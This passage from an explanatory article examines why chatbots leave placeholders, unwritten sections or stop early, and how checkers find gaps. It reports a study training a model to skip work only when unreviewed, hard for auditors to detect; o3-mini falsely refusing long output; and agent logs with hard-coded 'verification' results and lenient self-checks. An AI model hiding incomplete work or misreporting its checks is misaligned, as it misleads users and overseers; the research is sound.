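A blank also can only mark a gap that the software has detected. The OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026) describes a Draft One report that said an officer had turned into a frog, an error caused by a Disney movie playing in the background. The software had audio for that part of the report, so nothing prompted it to leave a blank. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Ferguson (2025) writes that officers "fill in the blanks of a few facts" and submit the result as the official account. If that is all they do, the blanks could draw their attention away from errors elsewhere.

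These are serious objections to relying on blanks alone, but they don't make invented details any better. An officer has to take some action to remove a bracket. Even if they delete it carelessly, the report will lack a reason for the warning, and a supervisor or defense lawyer can ask about that. If the model had invented a reason, the officer could have submitted the report unedited, and nobody would have known to ask.

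People can also catch errors if they look for them. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report of it. For some participants, the report contained false information, which distorted their memory of the incident. Actively looking for errors largely reduced this effect, as did watching body camera footage. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) more cautiously call the protection "partial". The safeguard they tested was the search for errors, so assuming that a few blanks would prompt readers to search goes beyond these findings.

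Results from finished police reports are less encouraging. The ACLU describes a study in which 92 senior officers rated 80 reports, 20 of them produced with Draft One. The officers couldn't tell which ones those were, but they rated them lower for accuracy, at about the 36th percentile compared with the 50th. Ratings of overall quality did not differ reliably. The accuracy ratings measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not whether it was true. They also don't separate the effect of the blanks from the effects of Draft One's other features, and the reports might have been worse without blanks.

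Researchers could test the blanks more fairly by giving some officers drafts with [INSERT] statements and others drafts that leave out the same details without marking the gaps, then comparing the submitted reports with the footage. They would need to keep the first drafts, which Axon's product manager says the company doesn't store "by design".

Joan has even less protection than a police department, because her email program will send "[Landlord's Name]" without an error message. A chatbot can reduce the risk by listing the gaps in its opening line, where it now claims that the letter is ready. It could write, "Before you send this, add your landlord's name and the date you called." Joan would then have to overlook both this message and the brackets to send the letter unfinished.

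## Why do chatbots leave sections unwritten or stop early?

Joan had supplied all the figures for her letter, so missing facts can't explain why the paragraph about rent was left unwritten. The output limit can't explain it either, because the letter continues to "Sincerely", and output that hits the limit stops there. The limit is a more likely cause in a long report. English runs to about three words for every four tokens, so a model that can write 8,192 tokens has room for roughly 6,000 words, even if the user asks for 10,000. Cut-off output is simple to fix, since the developer can raise the limit if the model allows it, or the user can ask the chatbot to continue.

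In published tests, though, most short answers end well before the output limit. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, asked eight models for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. They set the limit as high as each commercial model allowed, and at about 32,000 tokens for the open ones. The models' answers averaged at most around 2,000 words. The researchers checked that the limit hadn't truncated any of them, so something else must explain why the models stopped early.

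### How far short do answers fall?

The most thorough test of whether models write to a requested length is *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2025). It has 360 items, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 questions, 120 creative writing tasks, 80 reasoning problems and 40 long documents to summarize. It combines each item with three kinds of length instruction ("equal to", "at most" and "at least") and ten lengths, which double from 16 words to 8,192, for a total of 10,800 cases. *LIFEBENCH* tested 26 models on these cases.

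The researchers measured each answer in two ways. The length deviation is the error as a share of the request:

deviation = (words written − words requested) / words requested

The length score turns this into a number from 0 to 100. For an exact length, the formula depends on the direction of the error:

- If the answer is too short, score = 100 × e^(5 × deviation).
- Otherwise, score = 100 × e^(−2 × deviation).

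If a user asks for exactly 1,000 words, a 500-word answer has a deviation of −0.5 and scores 100 × e^(−2.5), or about 8. A 1,500-word answer has a deviation of 0.5 and scores 100 × e^(−1), or about 37. Zhang and colleagues penalize short answers more because a user can delete extra words but would have to write missing ones.

On exact lengths, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. The other three were OpenAI's o3-mini with 75.4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode with 61.3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 60.0. The scoring is strict, and a score below 60 can mean a small miss, since an answer only 11% too short already falls below that mark. The scoring for "at most" requests is lenient. Any answer under the maximum gets 100, so a model could reply to a request for at most 8,192 words with a single sentence and get full marks. GPT-4o averaged 97 on these requests. The scores don't measure whether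 an answer has all its parts, so a 1,000-word report without its conclusion gets 100 if the user asked for 1,000 words.

The deviations are more informative. The table converts the averages for exact lengths in English back into words.

| Words requested | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 950 | 890 | 1,540 | 1,080 |
| 2,048 | 1,110 | 1,580 | 2,810 | 2,190 |
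| 4,096 | 1,020 | 2,620 | 4,790 | 4,260 |
| 8,192 | 980 | 4,260 | 6,800 | 1,640 |

GPT-4o wrote about 1,000 words regardless of the length requested. Its output limit doesn't explain this, because 16,384 tokens is enough for some 12,000 words. The longest requests weren't a fair test of a few models that aren't in the table, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, because 8,192 English words don't fit within their output limit of 8,192 tokens.

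The researchers also tested the output limit directly by asking each model for at least 32,768 words, or about as many as its limit allowed if that was less. Only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, reached the requested length even in the longest tenth of their answers. Among the models that fell short, a small output limit held back only Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Qwen models. The others stopped long before reaching their limits.

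o3-mini collapses in the last row because it often refused. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues separate two kinds of refusal. In a *direct refusal*, the model declines and writes next to nothing, as when o3-mini replied, "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to produce an output that long." In a *refusal with attempt*, it writes that the full length is impossible but supplies an outline, a summary or the first part. Refusals of both kinds were negligible up to 1,024 words and stayed under 5% for most models at 4,096. At 8,192 words they averaged more than 10%, and o1-mini and o3-mini refused nearly half the time. Most of o3-mini's refusals were direct, while o1-mini usually made an attempt.

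o3-mini's claim about itself was false, since it could write up to 100,000 tokens, but the limit in the Model Spec's example of an acceptable partial answer was real. Still, a user who gets a refusal with attempt knows that the text is incomplete, whereas Joan's chatbot didn't tell her that hers was.

The count of refusals is approximate because the researchers found them by searching the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "a single response". They classed a matching answer as a direct refusal if it had fewer than 100 words and as a refusal with attempt if it had more. This rule would count a long story in which a character says "I'm sorry" as a refusal with attempt, but wouldn't count an answer that silently stops after 1,000 words.

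All these models date from 2025 or earlier. There doesn't seem to be a comparable test of long answers from models released in 2026, so the table is better evidence about causes than about what today's chatbots do.

### Short examples in training

Instruction tuning teaches a model where answers end, so short examples may teach it to stop early.

Bai and colleagues tested this with GLM-4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. They made three versions of a set of 180,000 training conversations, leaving out examples with answers longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. They trained a copy of the model on each version and asked the copies for texts of up to 4,000 words.

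| Longest answer in training | Share of examples kept | Longest answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The training sets in the last two rows differ by only about 3,400 conversations out of 180,000, yet the longest answers doubled in length. This comparison is the best evidence for any of the explanations in this section, because only the training examples changed. It comes from a single model, but it fits GPT-4o's tendency to stop at around a thousand words. Models could also pick up this tendency, like the use of bracketed placeholders, from training on older models' answers.

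Short training examples can't explain why Joan's letter was incomplete, because a full version would have been perhaps 200 words long, well within the length of text that any chatbot is trained on.

If short examples are the cause, the remedy is longer ones, but a model that stops at 2,000 words can't write them in a single response. Bai and colleagues solved this with a procedure called AgentWrite. GPT-4o first planned the text, with a main point and a word count for each paragraph. It then wrote the paragraphs one at a time, given the plan and everything it had written so far. This raised its longest outputs from about 2,000 words to about 20,000, with almost no change in quality as judged by GPT-4o. Writing all the paragraphs separately and at the same time gave worse results, mainly because the text was less coherent. Anyone can use the same approach by asking a chatbot for an outline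 and then for one section per message.

The researchers collected 6,000 long texts in this way and added them to the ordinary training examples. The resulting LongWriter models could write more than 10,000 words in one response, but they weren't good at matching a requested word count. In the LIFEBENCH results, the version based on Llama 3.1 gained 22 points on the 8,192-word requests, but its average score on exact-length requests was 31.9, below the ordinary Llama's 38.1.

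A successor tries to correct this with rewards instead of examples. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, let a model with 32 billion parameters write many answers to real users' requests and rewarded the better ones. The reward had three parts:

- Length. A second model estimated a suitable range for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. Answers in the range got full marks, and an answer half as long as the minimum got half.
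- Writing quality, as predicted by a model trained on people's preferences.
- Format, with a penalty for repetition. Without it, a model can reach the target by writing nearly the same paragraph again and again.

A version that planned the text before writing it reached a chess-style rating of about 1,200 on the researchers' own writing test, compared with about 700 for a version that wrote immediately. Further training on books, reports and papers before the reward stage brought the rating to about 1,400. However, the test used Qwen2.5-72B as its judge, and the researchers had built their writing-quality reward on the same model, so the ratings may be biased towards versions trained with that reward.

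### A preference for brevity

In late 2023, many GPT-4 users complained that it had become lazy. When they asked for a program, it would write part of the code and leave comments telling them to fill in the rest. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints that December, saying that it hadn't updated the model since November 11 and that any change was unintentional. In January 2024, it released a new preview version that was meant to leave fewer tasks incomplete. A popular theory was that GPT-4 had learned from human writing to do less work in December. One developer's experiment seemed to confirm this, but others couldn't reproduce the result, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a cause. Those models are long out of date, but people still call unfinished answers lazy.

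*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) reports tests of whether chatbots do everything a prompt asks for. Asked for a 1,000-word analysis, GPT-4o wrote 326 words. Asked for at least eight challenges in AI alignment, it listed five and gave no sign that any were missing. In an answer about quantum mechanics, it left out two of five topics. The models could write more than they did by default. When told to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible, GPT-4o lengthened its analysis to 988 words, and a DeepSeek model went from 130 words to 712.

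Ma and Liu suggest that preference training is responsible, because human graders may have marked down long-winded answers. That is possible, but their experiment doesn't test it, and they cite other work in which training rewarded long answers. The experiment is also very small, with just three prompts. And when the researchers added the instruction to be detailed, they also raised the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random. Either change could have lengthened the answers. (The list of challenges actually got shorter, from 299 words to 269.)

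The 326 words also look unusually low next to the LIFEBENCH results, where GPT-4o averaged about 950 words when asked for 1,024. Perhaps Ma and Liu's prompt or settings happened to produce a very short answer. Their result shows that GPT-4o can stop at a third of the requested length, but it shouldn't be treated as typical.

Comparing models with and without training is a better way to find out whether it makes answers shorter. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, April 2026) made this comparison, though it studied a different way of shortening answers. It gave models 40 requests for explanations, advice and analysis, and added small restrictions such as a ban on commas, on bullet points or on the word "the". The models mostly obeyed but wrote much less. In one example, the comma ban reduced an answer by Llama 3.1 8B from 685 tokens to 297.

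GPT-4o compared the restricted answers with the ordinary ones and rated how comprehensive each was. The restrictions lowered the ratings of seven instruction-tuned models by 17% to 48%. The effects were small and inconsistent in the *base models* behind three of these models, which have learned from general text but haven't been trained as assistants. Ratings fell by 8% for Llama and 11% for Mistral, and rose by 7% for Qwen.

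| Average rating out of 10 | Base model, unrestricted | Base model, restricted | Tuned model, unrestricted | Tuned model, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.0 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.8 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 4.7 |

The researchers conclude that instruction tuning makes models fragile because it ties their helpfulness to a few familiar patterns of answer. The ratings suggest a milder conclusion for two of the three models. The tuned Llama and Mistral started with higher ratings, and even under the restrictions they still did better than their base models, as far as ratings from separate comparisons can show. Only the tuned Qwen did worse than its base model.

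The models were capable of longer answers. When they wrote freely first and then rewrote the answer without commas or without "the", Llama kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when the ban applied from the start. Mistral improved from 52% to 91%, and Qwen from 13% to 59%. Someone who wants a thorough report in an unusual style can therefore ask for the report first and the style afterwards.

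According to Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, the models settle on a short answer before they write the first word. A simple statistical tool that used a model's internal state at the end of the prompt explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in answer length. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because two-thirds of the prompts contained a ban and answers to those were shorter. A tool that only recognized the ban would have predicted much of the difference.

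Ordinary instructions can have the same effect as the odd ones. When the researchers told Qwen to skip openings like "Certainly!", its average answer shrank from 448 words to 113. Asking for a professional tone also made answers less comprehensive, by 13% for Llama and 20% for Qwen. If a company gives its chatbot a few rules like these, its customers may get shorter, less complete documents even though nobody asked for brevity.

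A company that checks its documents one at a time might not notice that a restriction has made them less comprehensive. When GPT-4o mini graded Llama's answers singly, it found an average drop in quality of only 3.5%. When it compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, it found a 23.4% drop in comprehensiveness. For the ban on bullet points, single grading found no drop, while the comparison found a 12.9% drop. A short answer can be accurate and well written without showing the judge what a fuller answer would have contained.

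Two further checks support the comparisons, which might exaggerate the loss because judges tend to like longer answers. Ten human evaluators, who didn't know which answers were which, also rated Llama's restricted answers 27% less comprehensive. And when GPT-4o listed the factual claims in a sample of the unrestricted answers and looked for them in the restricted ones, it found only about half.

### Losing count and losing the place

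Writing exactly 1,000 words is harder for a language model because it works in tokens and nothing in the writing process keeps a count of the words.

Zhang and colleagues asked the models tested in LIFEBENCH to end each text by stating its length. When asked for long texts, the models typically wrote too little and overestimated how much they had written. They made the opposite mistakes when asked for short texts. GLM-4-9B tended to report the length the user had requested, regardless of how much it had written, so its word count was in effect a claim that the text was complete.

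Reasoning models can partly make up for this by counting in their hidden reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked for a story of exactly 16 words, wrote several drafts and numbered the words in each. In one draft it counted the final period as a word, then flagged the mistake. It used 466 words of reasoning to reach the correct length, and this method becomes unworkable long before the target reaches 8,192 words.

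In *LARFT* (Zhang, Du et al., 2026), several of the same researchers later tried to teach models to count words. They rewarded four small open models for writing to the requested length, and also showed the models their own texts and asked how many words each contained. Because a program can count words exactly, a failed attempt at a 500-word essay could still be used to teach the model what, for example, 320 words look like. Scores on three tests of length rose by 20.9 points on average, while general ability fell by about 1.5 points. Most of the improvement didn't depend on the counting lessons, since the best method without them came within 4.6 points of this result. *LARFT* only tested requests for fewer than 4,000 words.

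Losing count might explain why a text is too short, but not why it lacks a particular section. A model can also lose its place in the structure. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models for texts with up to 500 numbered sections, five times for each request. With 100 sections requested, GPT-4o mini wrote seven on average and DeepSeek-V3 about 21. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two. Models failed about half the time on requests for up to 50 sections, and every time on longer ones. (Most of these models are from 2024 and 2025.)

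Some answers stopped early, occasionally with "I hope these sections are helpful." In others, the model wrote the first few sections in order and then skipped to the last one. These are the closest parallel to Joan's letter, which also has a beginning and an end but is missing text in between. Her letter had only a few parts, though, and none of these experiments tested anything so short.

To find out what goes wrong, He and colleagues examined *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it computes the next token. When models wrote a diary with 40 requested sections, attention to the instructions rose briefly at the start of each new section. In one small Qwen model, these peaks stopped after about 1,500 tokens, and the text repeated itself from then on. In a larger one, an unusually high peak came just before the model skipped ahead to the final section.

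The researchers rightly call this evidence correlational. A model may attend less to the instructions because it has already begun to end the text, so the change in attention could be a result of stopping early rather than its cause. They also suggest that models stop early because the prompt no longer fits in the context window, but this seems unlikely for answers of one or two thousand words from models that can handle a hundred thousand tokens.

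Their remedy directly changes how the model chooses tokens, and it works whatever the cause. The software sets the probability of the end token and of phrases such as "I hope these" to zero until the model reaches the last section. When a section reaches its planned length, the software waits for the end of a sentence and then makes the title of the next section much more likely. When asked for 100 sections, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an average of 445 words without the intervention and 15,651 with it, about 78% of the requested length. An AI judge rated its stories as highly as before. LongWriter's Llama model averaged 6,320 words on the same task, much of it repetition.

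This only helps developers who can change a model's probabilities and know in advance which sections the document needs. It also can't guarantee that a section contains anything useful. Joan's letter already had a heading about the rent reduction, so it would have passed a rule that requires headings.

### Too many requirements

The more a prompt asks for, the more likely the answer is to leave something out. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) has results for models from 2026. It tested five models on short essays that had to obey between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always the same, including the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence. The rest required or prohibited particular words. The table gives the share of essays from the two newest models that obeyed every rule.

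| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 92% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% |
| 120 | 0% | 0% |

Some of this decline would occur even if adding rules made none of them harder to follow. A model that follows each rule 99.4% of the time, independently of the others, will follow all ten rules in 94% of its essays, as Claude Sonnet 5 did. The same model would follow all 40 rules in 79% of its essays, but Sonnet did so in only 24%, so each rule became harder to follow as more were added.

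The experiment measures whether models follow rules, not whether their text is complete. An essay that uses one forbidden word counts as a failure, though most readers would call it finished. A request for a business report might also have 40 requirements, but many would be whole topics, and a model may be less likely to forget a topic than to use a forbidden word.

When a prompt presented 40 or more rules as running prose or a table, Gemini often returned no essay, only the end of what looked like its private check of the rules. The other models didn't have this problem with these formats, so a developer who tests a prompt on one model and uses it with another could easily miss it.

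To fix omissions, Ma and Liu recommend asking the model, or a second one, to list the requested items that are missing and then supply them. They cite earlier work in which a similar procedure doubled the rate at which GPT-4o followed ten instructions at once, from about 15% to about 30%. The procedure suits omissions like the missing alignment challenges, where the model evidently had enough information to continue.

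### A model trained to do half the job

In all of these cases the developers presumably wanted complete answers, but a model can also be trained to leave work undone. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to do this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. When a user asked it to carry out a task on each item in a list, the model skipped some items, but only if its instructions suggested that nobody would review the answer before the user saw it. The researchers also trained a control model without this habit.

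The researchers couldn't tell the two models apart with ordinary tests. They tried ten ways of provoking the models to leave work undone, such as writing the start of the answer for the model or having it play a different character, and collected 100 answers from each model with each method. Both models left work undone at about the same rate.

A little more training did separate the two models. The researchers gave both models 450 examples of blatantly incomplete work, but let the training change only a small, randomly chosen share of the adjustable parameters. The model that already had the habit began to show it everywhere sooner than the control learned it from scratch. Laziness was the hardest of the five hidden behaviors to bring out. The difference between the models was clearest when the training could change 10% to 50% of the parameters, while 3% to 10% was enough for most of the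 other behaviors. The method also needs examples of the behavior to train on, so an auditor must already suspect laziness.

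## How do programs find placeholders and missing parts?

Many gaps in ordinary drafts are easy to find, although a deliberately trained habit of skipping work is hard to detect. A *checker*, a program that applies fixed rules to a text, could have found both brackets in Joan's letter almost instantly. It would not have found the missing arithmetic unless someone had also written a rule for that kind of gap.

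### Building a checker

Suppose Joan now asks the chatbot for a short report on the boiler for her tenants' association. She wants sections called Summary, Timeline, Costs and Next steps, with at least 25 words in each. The chatbot returns this:

> **Summary**
>
> The boiler has been out since November 3. The landlord wrote that "the enginer [sic] has ordered a part for [the boiler]."
>
> **What happened**
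>
> Tenants phoned on November 4 and wrote on November 10. An engineer, (name), came on 2026-11-XX, found the panel showing INSERT KEY, and left. The `[housing code](URL)` gives landlords [number] days to restore heat.
>
> **Costs**
>
> This section will set out what the failure has cost each household, including heaters, electricity and lost rent, and how we calculated each figure.
>
> **Next steps**
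>
> The association will meet on Friday, time and place to follow.

The report has six gaps: the engineer's name, the date of his visit, the address of the link, the number of days, the costs, and the details of the meeting.

The simplest rule searches for square brackets with a *regular expression*, a formula for a pattern of characters, such as `\[.+?\]`. The `\[` matches an opening bracket, `.+?` matches the shortest possible run of characters after it, and `\]` matches the closing bracket. Without the question mark, the search would match everything from "[sic" to "boiler]" as one item. The pattern finds four pairs of brackets in the report, but only "[number]" is a placeholder.

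The checker therefore needs exceptions. It can skip brackets that contain only a number, which are usually citations, and brackets directly followed by a round bracket, which are how links look in Markdown, the formatting code that chatbots commonly use. It can also skip a short list of editorial notes, such as "sic" and "emphasis added". These exceptions stop the checker from flagging "[sic]" and the link to the housing code. It still flags "[the boiler]", which clarifies the quotation, because no list could include everything an editor might put in brackets.

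Exceptions work better in computer code, which has stricter conventions. The *template_strings* check from nf-core, a community that shares software for analyzing scientific data, fails if double braces such as `{{ pipeline_name }}` are left over from the template. It ignores braces with a dollar sign in front, because GitHub's automation system uses those in finished code.

Further patterns can cover marks other than brackets. The checker might search for TBD, TODO, INSERT and "coming soon", for XX in a date, and for a label such as "Phone:" with nothing after it. For variables that an application failed to fill, it could borrow from neokapi's *Placeholder Check tool*, which recognizes `{{name}}`, `${name}`, `%s` and several other styles. (That tool is for translators and looks for the opposite fault, a variable that is in the original but missing from the translation.)

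A program that checks only one type of document can search for a very short list of placeholders. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet standards in a numbered series called RFCs, and drafts often have to cite a standard that has no number yet. IETF's *Placeholders* describes a check for eight strings, including RFCTBD, RFCXX and RFC0000. These strings rarely belong in a finished standard, so the check should raise few false alarms, but it will miss any gap that an author marks differently.

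The type of mark can also suggest what went wrong. *Lorem ipsum in production*, a documentation page for the website checker squirrelscan, explains that filler text means someone published the page before writing it. Raw template code means the template software never processed that text, and a visible "undefined" means the code tried to print a missing value. A checker for chatbot drafts could sort its findings similarly. Double braces usually require fixing the application, while "[Landlord's Name]" requires asking the user for the name.

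These patterns can't find a missing section. To find one, the checker compares the headings in the text with the list of sections Joan requested, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. A length check then counts the words under each heading. This check is crude, but it would easily have caught GPT-4o's tendency to write about 1,000 words when the user asked for 8,192.

Finally, the checker can read the stop code, the provider's label for why the answer ended. It needs to check for more than max_tokens, Claude's code for an answer that reached the output limit. AWS's *MessageStopEvent* lists nine codes for Amazon's cloud service, including those for a full context window, filtered content and malformed output.

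The code also applies only to the response it comes with. When Claude searches the web on Anthropic's servers, it may pause partway through a long answer until the application asks it to continue. Anthropic provides a programming example for this and warns that it returns only the last response, which holds the final part of the answer. A developer who overlooks the warning could save a report that is missing its beginning but is labeled end_turn.

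Each of these rules can go wrong in both directions:

| Rule | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Square brackets | "[sic]" | "(name)", which is in round brackets |
| Exceptions | "[the boiler]", which isn't on the list | `[housing code](URL)`, skipped as a link although it has no address |
| Other marks | "INSERT KEY", copied from the boiler's panel | "time and place to follow" |
| Headings | "Timeline" is absent, but "What happened" covers it | "Costs" is present, but there are no costs under it |
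| Length | The summary is complete in 22 words | The promise under "Costs" runs to 27 words |
| Stop code | max_tokens, if the chatbot finishes the report and then hits the limit while offering a shorter version | end_turn, if the chatbot ends this report by itself |

With all six rules in place and the code end_turn, the checker raises seven alarms about Joan's report. Three point to real gaps: the number of days, the date, and the "Next steps" section, which happens to be short as well as incomplete. The checker misses the other three gaps. The report contains a trap for every rule, so the checker should do better on ordinary drafts.

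### How many alarms are real?

*Recall* is the share of real faults that a checker flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged items that are real faults. For Joan's report, recall is three out of six, or 50%, and precision is three out of seven, or 43%.

A company with many drafts may care more about whether the checker picks out the right documents than about whether it finds every gap in them. Suppose it runs a checker on 200 drafts, and a careful reader then establishes which ones have gaps. The figures are invented:

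| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with gaps | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Clean drafts | 20 | 150 | 170 |

The checker catches 27 of the 30 drafts with gaps, so its recall is 90%. It flags 47 drafts in all, so its precision is 27/47, or 57%. Reviewers will find no gaps in 20 of the flagged drafts, and may start to dismiss the flags without looking.

Now the company adds a list of exceptions that removes 15 of the 20 false alarms. Precision rises to 27/32, or 84%, and recall stays at 90% if the exceptions hide no real gaps. But an exception can hide a real gap, as the one for links did in Joan's report. If the list hid the gaps in two of the 27 drafts that the program had correctly flagged, precision and recall would both be 25/30, or 83%.

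Precision also depends on how common gaps are. Suppose a better chatbot leaves gaps in only 3% of drafts instead of 15%. Suppose also that the checker, without its exceptions, still catches 90% of the drafts with gaps and flags the same share of clean ones. Of 2,000 drafts, 60 would have gaps and the checker would catch 54, but it would also flag about 228 clean drafts. Precision would fall to 19% even though the checker hadn't changed. A company that upgrades its chatbot may therefore need to narrow what its checker counts as a fault.

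Recall matters more than precision when a person reviews each alarm, because dismissing a false alarm such as "[sic]" takes a few seconds, while mailing a letter with a missed "[Landlord's Name]" is embarrassing. False alarms do more harm if a program acts on them automatically, since it may change a sentence that was fine. There don't seem to be published precision and recall figures for chatbot drafts, so a developer would have to measure both on a labeled sample.

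### A test that rewards brackets

The best-known use of such rules in AI research is IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions. One of its instructions, to include bracketed placeholders, also appears in training data. Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced the test in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) to avoid relying on human graders, who are slow and expensive, or AI graders, which may be wrong. It uses 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more of these instructions.

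One of the 25 requires a minimum number of bracketed placeholders. For example, a prompt in a copy of the data on Hugging Face calls for a high school graduate's résumé with at least 12 placeholders, such as [address] and [name]. The request is reasonable because the prompt includes no details about the graduate and the result is in effect a template.

The published code applies the rule as written. In Google Research's test cases for its checker, a text with the fields [Name], [Email], [Phone], [Address] and [Website] should pass when five placeholders are required. A sentence with six blanks, each marked [adjective], [noun] or [verb], should fail when seven are required.

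Joan's complaint letter, with its two brackets, would pass IFEval's check if the prompt asked for at least two placeholders. A checker for finished letters could use the same pattern and count, but would accept only a count of zero. The two rules suit different requests, so a developer who borrows IFEval's check to look for unfinished documents has to reverse it.

IFEval's rule for sections is less useful for judging completeness, even when the user asked for sections. Another of Google's test cases requires at least two sections, each with a heading, and the text that passes has only "[content of section 1]" under the first heading and "[content of section 2]" under the second. This is acceptable in a test of whether a model follows a formatting instruction, but a high IFEval score is not evidence that a model finishes its documents.

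Zhou and colleagues report a strict and a loose score because exact matching can be unfair. If a prompt asks the model to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the last words in bold, the formatting marks make the strict check fail. The loose check also tries the answer without such marks, without its first line, without its last line, and with every combination of these changes. The answer passes if any of the eight variants does. This can wrongly pass some answers, such as an essay that is too long until its first line is removed. The two scores were close for GPT-4 in 2023, which followed all the instructions in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one.

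Dropping the first line is meant to remove introductions such as "Sure, here it is:", but in Joan's case it would also have removed the claim that her letter was ready to send. The loose score therefore leaves out the sort of statement that might mislead a user about an unfinished document.

IFEval is still widely used. The UK government's library of AI tests includes it, with instructions in Inspect Evals' *IFEval*. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) also builds on the test and corrects a few faulty prompts. One asks for at least four # characters, although the original program could count only the letters a to z. Another asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but the program's setting for that prompt requires fewer than six, so a correct answer fails.

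Later versions of the software can introduce new errors. The testing library context_bench supports 19 of the 25 instruction types and automatically passes any type it doesn't recognize. The instruction to write several sections isn't among the 19, so an answer with no sections would pass. A checker for unfinished documents should instead report any rule it couldn't apply.

### Agents that search their own reports

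AI agents that write long reports now run checks of this kind on their own work. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 research problems each and asked for a scientific paper on every problem, with the code and records behind it. The logs show that one agent, Claude Opus 5, searched both the source files and the finished PDF of a paper on quantum computing for "placeholder", TODO, TBD, XXX and FIXME.

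Searching both the source files and the PDF is sensible because a mark in the source may be a private comment that never appears in print, while the software that builds the PDF can insert marks that aren't in the source, such as the double question mark for a broken cross-reference. When searching the PDF, Claude also looked for those question marks and for stray dashes. It found nothing in either version, but its search of the source files skipped any line containing the words "unfilled marker".

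The same log shows how narrow such rules can be. Claude's check for outdated numbers only recognized digits, so it missed the phrase "one of the three". Another check confirmed that every citation led to an entry in the reference list, but it didn't test whether there were enough entries. The paper passed with 39 entries, although 18 other sources saved in a file had not been cited. Claude later found and corrected both problems.

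Claude didn't correct everything, however. The task required evidence that each operation in the quantum circuits was allowed, but Claude's audit relied on totals. None of its 15 submissions counted as complete under the strictest grading, in which an AI judge applied requirements that scientists had reviewed. Across all nine agents, only one of the 135 submissions was complete, and 128 had inadequate files or records, such as a missing plan or training log. Searching for placeholder text such as "TODO" can't detect missing files.

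A check can also miss an omission if it is built from a list that has the same omission. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of mathematical function under two settings, but its schedule of experiments left out all four under one of the settings. It then built its completion check from the schedule instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 out of 41 experiments finished even though four planned experiments were missing. For the same reason, a program that checks a report for missing headings should get the list of required headings from the user's request, not from an outline that the chatbot wrote.

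In another log, an agent ran a command that printed a long summary titled "RE-VERIFICATION #2 (independent, from clean build)". The command searched for placeholders and found none. But several other results were fixed text that the agent had typed into the command, including "7/7" for required sections and "180/180 exact" for table cells. The agent may have established these figures earlier, but the command didn't recheck them. The agent then declared, "Nothing is unfilled and no experiment remains incomplete." Anyone who relies on an agent's checks should therefore also look at how it obtained the results.

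### Sending faults back for repair

Once a checker has found a gap, a program can prompt the model to fix it and then check again. The simplest loop handles cut-off output. In Anthropic's sample code, the function get_complete_response prompts Claude to continue from where it left off whenever the stop code is max_tokens, then joins the pieces. It makes at most three requests of 4,096 tokens each, enough for about 9,000 words. If the third piece also hits the limit, the function returns the incomplete text without a warning. It also treats an answer that filled the context window as finished. A developer who uses it should check the last stop code before accepting the text.

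Unwritten sections need a more specific request. *Incremental Open-Ended Deep Research with Structured Harness* (2026) includes instructions for a system in which one agent manages a report and another writes it. The manager must send faulty chapters back with specific instructions, and the writer then rewrites those chapters and reassembles the report. The manager must not attempt a large rewrite itself by editing the file. This division should help protect the chapters that were already good.

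Lee and colleagues used a broader loop because agents in their early experiments often stopped before they had finished. Whenever an agent ended its session, the software restarted it and had it assess its own work, until the agent judged the work complete or had gone through five rounds. The loop didn't guarantee a complete submission, and how much it helped is unknown because the researchers didn't test agents without it. They found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of 64 sampled submissions. An agent that wrongly judges its paper complete also ends the loop early.

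There are few measurements of the benefit. In the clearest one so far, which Ma and Liu cite, a procedure of this type doubled the rate at which GPT-4o followed ten instructions at once. However, that result comes from an old model and short tasks.

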